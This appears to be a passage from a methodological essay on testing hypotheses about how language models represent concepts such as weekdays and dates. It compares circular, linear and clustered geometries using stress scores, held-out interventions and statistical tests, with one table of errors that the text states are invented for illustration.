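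Some statistical criteria correct for flexibility by adding a penalty for each free parameter. Here that penalty would depend on the width of the activations. After compression to 64 components, seven free vectors need 448 parameters and the circle needs 199, so the gap shrinks from 16,377 to 249 even though the arrangement of the days may not have changed.

Predicting activations on new prompts about the same days is a better test, but which hypothesis predicts best can depend on the sample size. Suppose the code is the mixture from the table, with a total power of 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05 in each of 4,096 dimensions. With ten prompts per day, a circle predicts the activations slightly better than seven free vectors do, because it has fewer parameters to estimate. With about twelve or more, the free vectors predict better.

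Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, made the choice between shapes a formal comparison. Each candidate shape, such as a line, a circle or a set of equidistant clusters, specifies an ideal distance d(i, j) between every two examples. The method finds a linear map W that reproduces these distances on training examples, then measures its error, called stress, on new ones:

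S = Σ (|Wx(i) − Wx(j)| − d(i, j))² / Σ d(i, j)²

Here x(i) is the activation for example i, and the sums run over pairs of examples. Lower stress means a better match.

For the weekdays, this comparison would favour the circle too easily. Even if the model represents the days as seven perpendicular vectors, a linear map can send them to seven points on a circle, so without noise the circle would have zero stress, even on new prompts. Tiblias and colleagues also mapped activations to only three dimensions, which can hold at most four equidistant clusters, though they report similar results with more dimensions. Holding out whole days instead of prompts would test the circle against seven separate directions. Random splits of their dataset of 365 calendar dates partly do this, because roughly three in ten test dates would be missing from the training data.

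### Scoring hypotheses on held-out interventions

Predicting interventions is a stricter test because every hypothesis has to say what the network will do. The researcher first fits each hypothesis to some interventions, such as replacing one day with another. Each fitted hypothesis then predicts a probability for every day, plus one for all other words, after interventions of a different kind. If q is the predicted distribution and p is the model's actual output, the error is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

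error = Σ p·log₂(p/q)

The score is zero for a perfect prediction and infinite if the hypothesis gave zero probability to something that happened, so each predicted distribution q should give every outcome at least a small probability. All the hypotheses should use the same rule to turn an activation's position into probabilities. Otherwise, a hypothesis with the wrong shape could score well because its rule is more flexible.

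The error is easier to interpret next to the error from predicting that the intervention has no effect:

score = 1 − (error of the hypothesis) / (error of predicting no effect)

*Beliefs in feedback* (2026) used a similar comparison on transformers that track the beliefs of interacting agents. Bayes' rule gives the correct prediction for any set of beliefs, so the expected result of each patch was known exactly. Patching in a different belief closed about 98% of the gap between a patch with no effect and the correct prediction. Partial patches gave intermediate predictions, which would be unexpected if the model had memorised a few separate states.

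The table below is a worked example for the weekdays. **All the errors are invented.** The researcher fitted the hypotheses only to interventions that replace one day with another. For the withheld day, the researcher refitted each hypothesis without one day and predicted the effects of interventions that target that day.

| Prediction | Replacements (fitted) | Five additions | Midpoints of straight paths | Withheld day | Held-out average | Score |
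|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 2.40 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0% |
| Seven free vectors | 0.05 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 40% |
| Hierarchical | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 45% |
| Circle | 0.20 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 70% |
| Graded line | 0.90 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 25% |

Seven free vectors and the hierarchy fit the replacements best, but the circle has by far the lowest average held-out error. On midpoints, however, the circle's error is three times that of the free vectors. A study with more midpoints could have reversed the ranking, so the researcher should choose the mix of interventions in advance and report the results for each kind separately.

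In this example, the circle is the best of the four hypotheses but still inadequate. A ring with additional dimensions might explain all three columns. Because these results suggested this hypothesis, the researcher would have to test it on new interventions.

A hypothesis can also score well for the wrong reason. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that an intervention can push activations away from natural ones and switch on hidden pathways that produce the expected output. The researcher should therefore record how far each edited activation lies from natural activations, and check whether the hypotheses rank the same when only the closest edited activations are scored.

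### What statistical tests of the linear hypothesis reject

Lee and colleagues found only two studies that test the linear hypothesis statistically, with a null hypothesis that the data can reject. Both studies rejected their null, but neither null is one of the rival hypotheses.

Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, tested two image classifiers. They trained linear probes on the second-to-last layer to predict yes/no properties that people had labelled in photographs. The null hypothesis was 50% accuracy, which is chance on a balanced sample. They repeated the sampling ten times and required a p-value below 0.05/85 to correct for 85 comparisons. Most properties met this threshold.

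Rejecting this null shows that a linear probe can read the property better than chance. It doesn't show that the network learned the property, because probes could also read some properties, such as whether an image is unusually dark, from the raw pixels or an untrained network. It also isn't evidence against a curve, because linear probes can read curves too. In a separate experiment on artificial images, Reizinger and colleagues left out periodic properties such as orientation because networks may map them to a curved manifold, so the experiment omitted the hardest test of linearity.

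Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, tested whether embeddings are sums of parts. They used 2,458 sentences, each labelled with three or four of 47 concepts, such as a location or a film genre. They averaged the sentence embeddings for each of the 90 combinations of concepts, estimated one vector per concept from 89 of these averages, and predicted the remaining average by adding its concepts' vectors. To simulate the null hypothesis that the labels are unrelated to the embeddings, they shuffled the labels 100 times.

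For Llama 2, the predicted and actual embeddings had a mean cosine of 0.94, compared with 0.82 for shuffled labels. The actual embedding was among the five nearest to the prediction 52% of the time, compared with 5% after shuffling. The shuffled baseline is essential because the cosine can be high even when the labels are wrong. In an untrained BERT model, it was 0.99 with both real and shuffled labels, because all the embeddings were nearly identical.

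The baseline also changes Guo and colleagues' conclusion that additivity drops at the last layer of SBERT, a sentence-embedding model. The cosine with the real labels falls from 0.94 to 0.78 there, but the cosine with shuffled labels falls further, from 0.83 to 0.49, so the advantage of the real labels grows from 0.11 to 0.29. Retrieval accuracy falls only from 62% to 59%.

Rejecting the shuffled null shows only that the labels help to predict embeddings. The untrained BERT already retrieved the right combination 44% of the time, compared with 44–55% after training, probably because sentences about the same concepts share words. The test also can't distinguish between the weekday codes, because with one label per day it would estimate a free vector for each of the seven days.

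Lee and colleagues object more generally that a null hypothesis needs an assumption about what embeddings look like without linear structure, and that this assumption is hard to justify. Rejecting the claim that embeddings follow a normal distribution, for example, gives little support to any particular alternative. Comparing the errors of rival hypotheses on the same held-out interventions avoids this problem, although the correct hypothesis may not be among those compared.

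### How many prompts, values, layers and models

More prompts make the centroids more precise, but there are still only seven days to hold out. If two hypotheses are equally good, each has an even chance of predicting a held-out day better. A given hypothesis would then win on at least six of the seven days 6.3% of the time, so only winning on all seven (0.8%) would be convincing. With the twelve months, winning on at least ten is enough (1.9%). These figures are rough because the fits share most of their data, so the held-out results aren't independent.

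Resampling doesn't add evidence of this kind. Tiblias and colleagues ranked seven shapes by stress, using ten-fold cross-validation repeated five times. They then applied a Friedman test, whose null hypothesis is that all the shapes rank equally, and a Nemenyi test, which compares them in pairs. This left ties, so they repeated the procedure with 500 bootstrap samples drawn from the same data. For seven shapes, the smallest significant difference in average rank falls from 1.27 with 50 runs to 0.40 with 500. The bootstrap shows that a small difference is stable in this dataset, but a new set of prompts might not reproduce it.

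A shape that appears across varied prompts is less likely to depend on one template. The prompts in the study by Tiblias and colleagues were more varied than the weekday and month prompts of Engels and colleagues. Pairs of prompts averaged 0.80 to 0.85 on a standard measure of text similarity in the first study, compared with 0.96 in the second.

Testing every layer increases the chance of a false positive. If no layer has a real effect, 32 independent tests at the 5% level will produce at least one false positive 81% of the time. The actual chance is lower because neighbouring layers have similar activations. A Bonferroni correction would still require a p-value of at most 0.05/32, or about 0.0016. The smallest p-value possible with 100 shuffles is about 0.01, so meeting this threshold takes at least 639 shuffles. Using separate prompts to choose a single layer to test avoids the need for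 this correction.

Replicating a result across models supports only the claim that was tested in each model. Tiblias and colleagues found mostly the same best-fitting shapes in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, and in Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. But only the instruction-tuned Llama models answered the questions better than chance, so the results from the other families are evidence that the shape exists, not that the models use it. The team tested whether a model uses the shape by adding noise to the fitted subspace, but only in one Llama model with 3 billion parameters. Models trained on similar text may also share a shape because they share word statistics, so a model trained on different text would be a more independent check.

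### When the tests disagree

Tests may disagree only because one of them is weak, so the researcher should first check how well each test recognised planted codes at the noise level of the real data. If a test finds a planted hierarchy only 40% of the time, its failure to find one in the real data is weak evidence that none exists.

If both tests are reliable, they may measure different things. Yao and colleagues call the linear hypothesis a family of claims, and methods that seem to study the same representation may test different claims in that family. Qwen, for example, stores numbers on a curve but can compare them along a line. When centroid tests and interventions disagree, conclusions about what the model uses should rest on the interventions, provided they keep activations close to natural ones.

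The structure can also change between layers, as it does when Llama turns a ring of weekdays into an ordinary sum and back into a ring. Averaging scores over the layers would suggest a mixture that no layer contains, so the researcher should report scores for each layer and token separately.

Tasks can have the same effect. Tiblias and colleagues gave models sentences about three people who each did something on a different date, followed by one of several questions. When the question asked who did it first, a circle of dates was the best fit to the activations at the last token. When it asked who did it in a particular season, separate clusters were the best fit. A claim that "the model stores dates on a circle" would be right for the first question and wrong for the second, although the sentences were of the same kind.

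If no hypothesis wins under the rules set in advance, the researcher should report the result as inconclusive. Tiblias and colleagues suggest that such a result calls for new hypotheses, perhaps with several geometries in the same model. A mix of geometries could explain almost any pattern after the fact, so a hypothesis of this kind is testable only if it predicts which layers or questions will produce each geometry. The researcher then has to check those predictions on new data.
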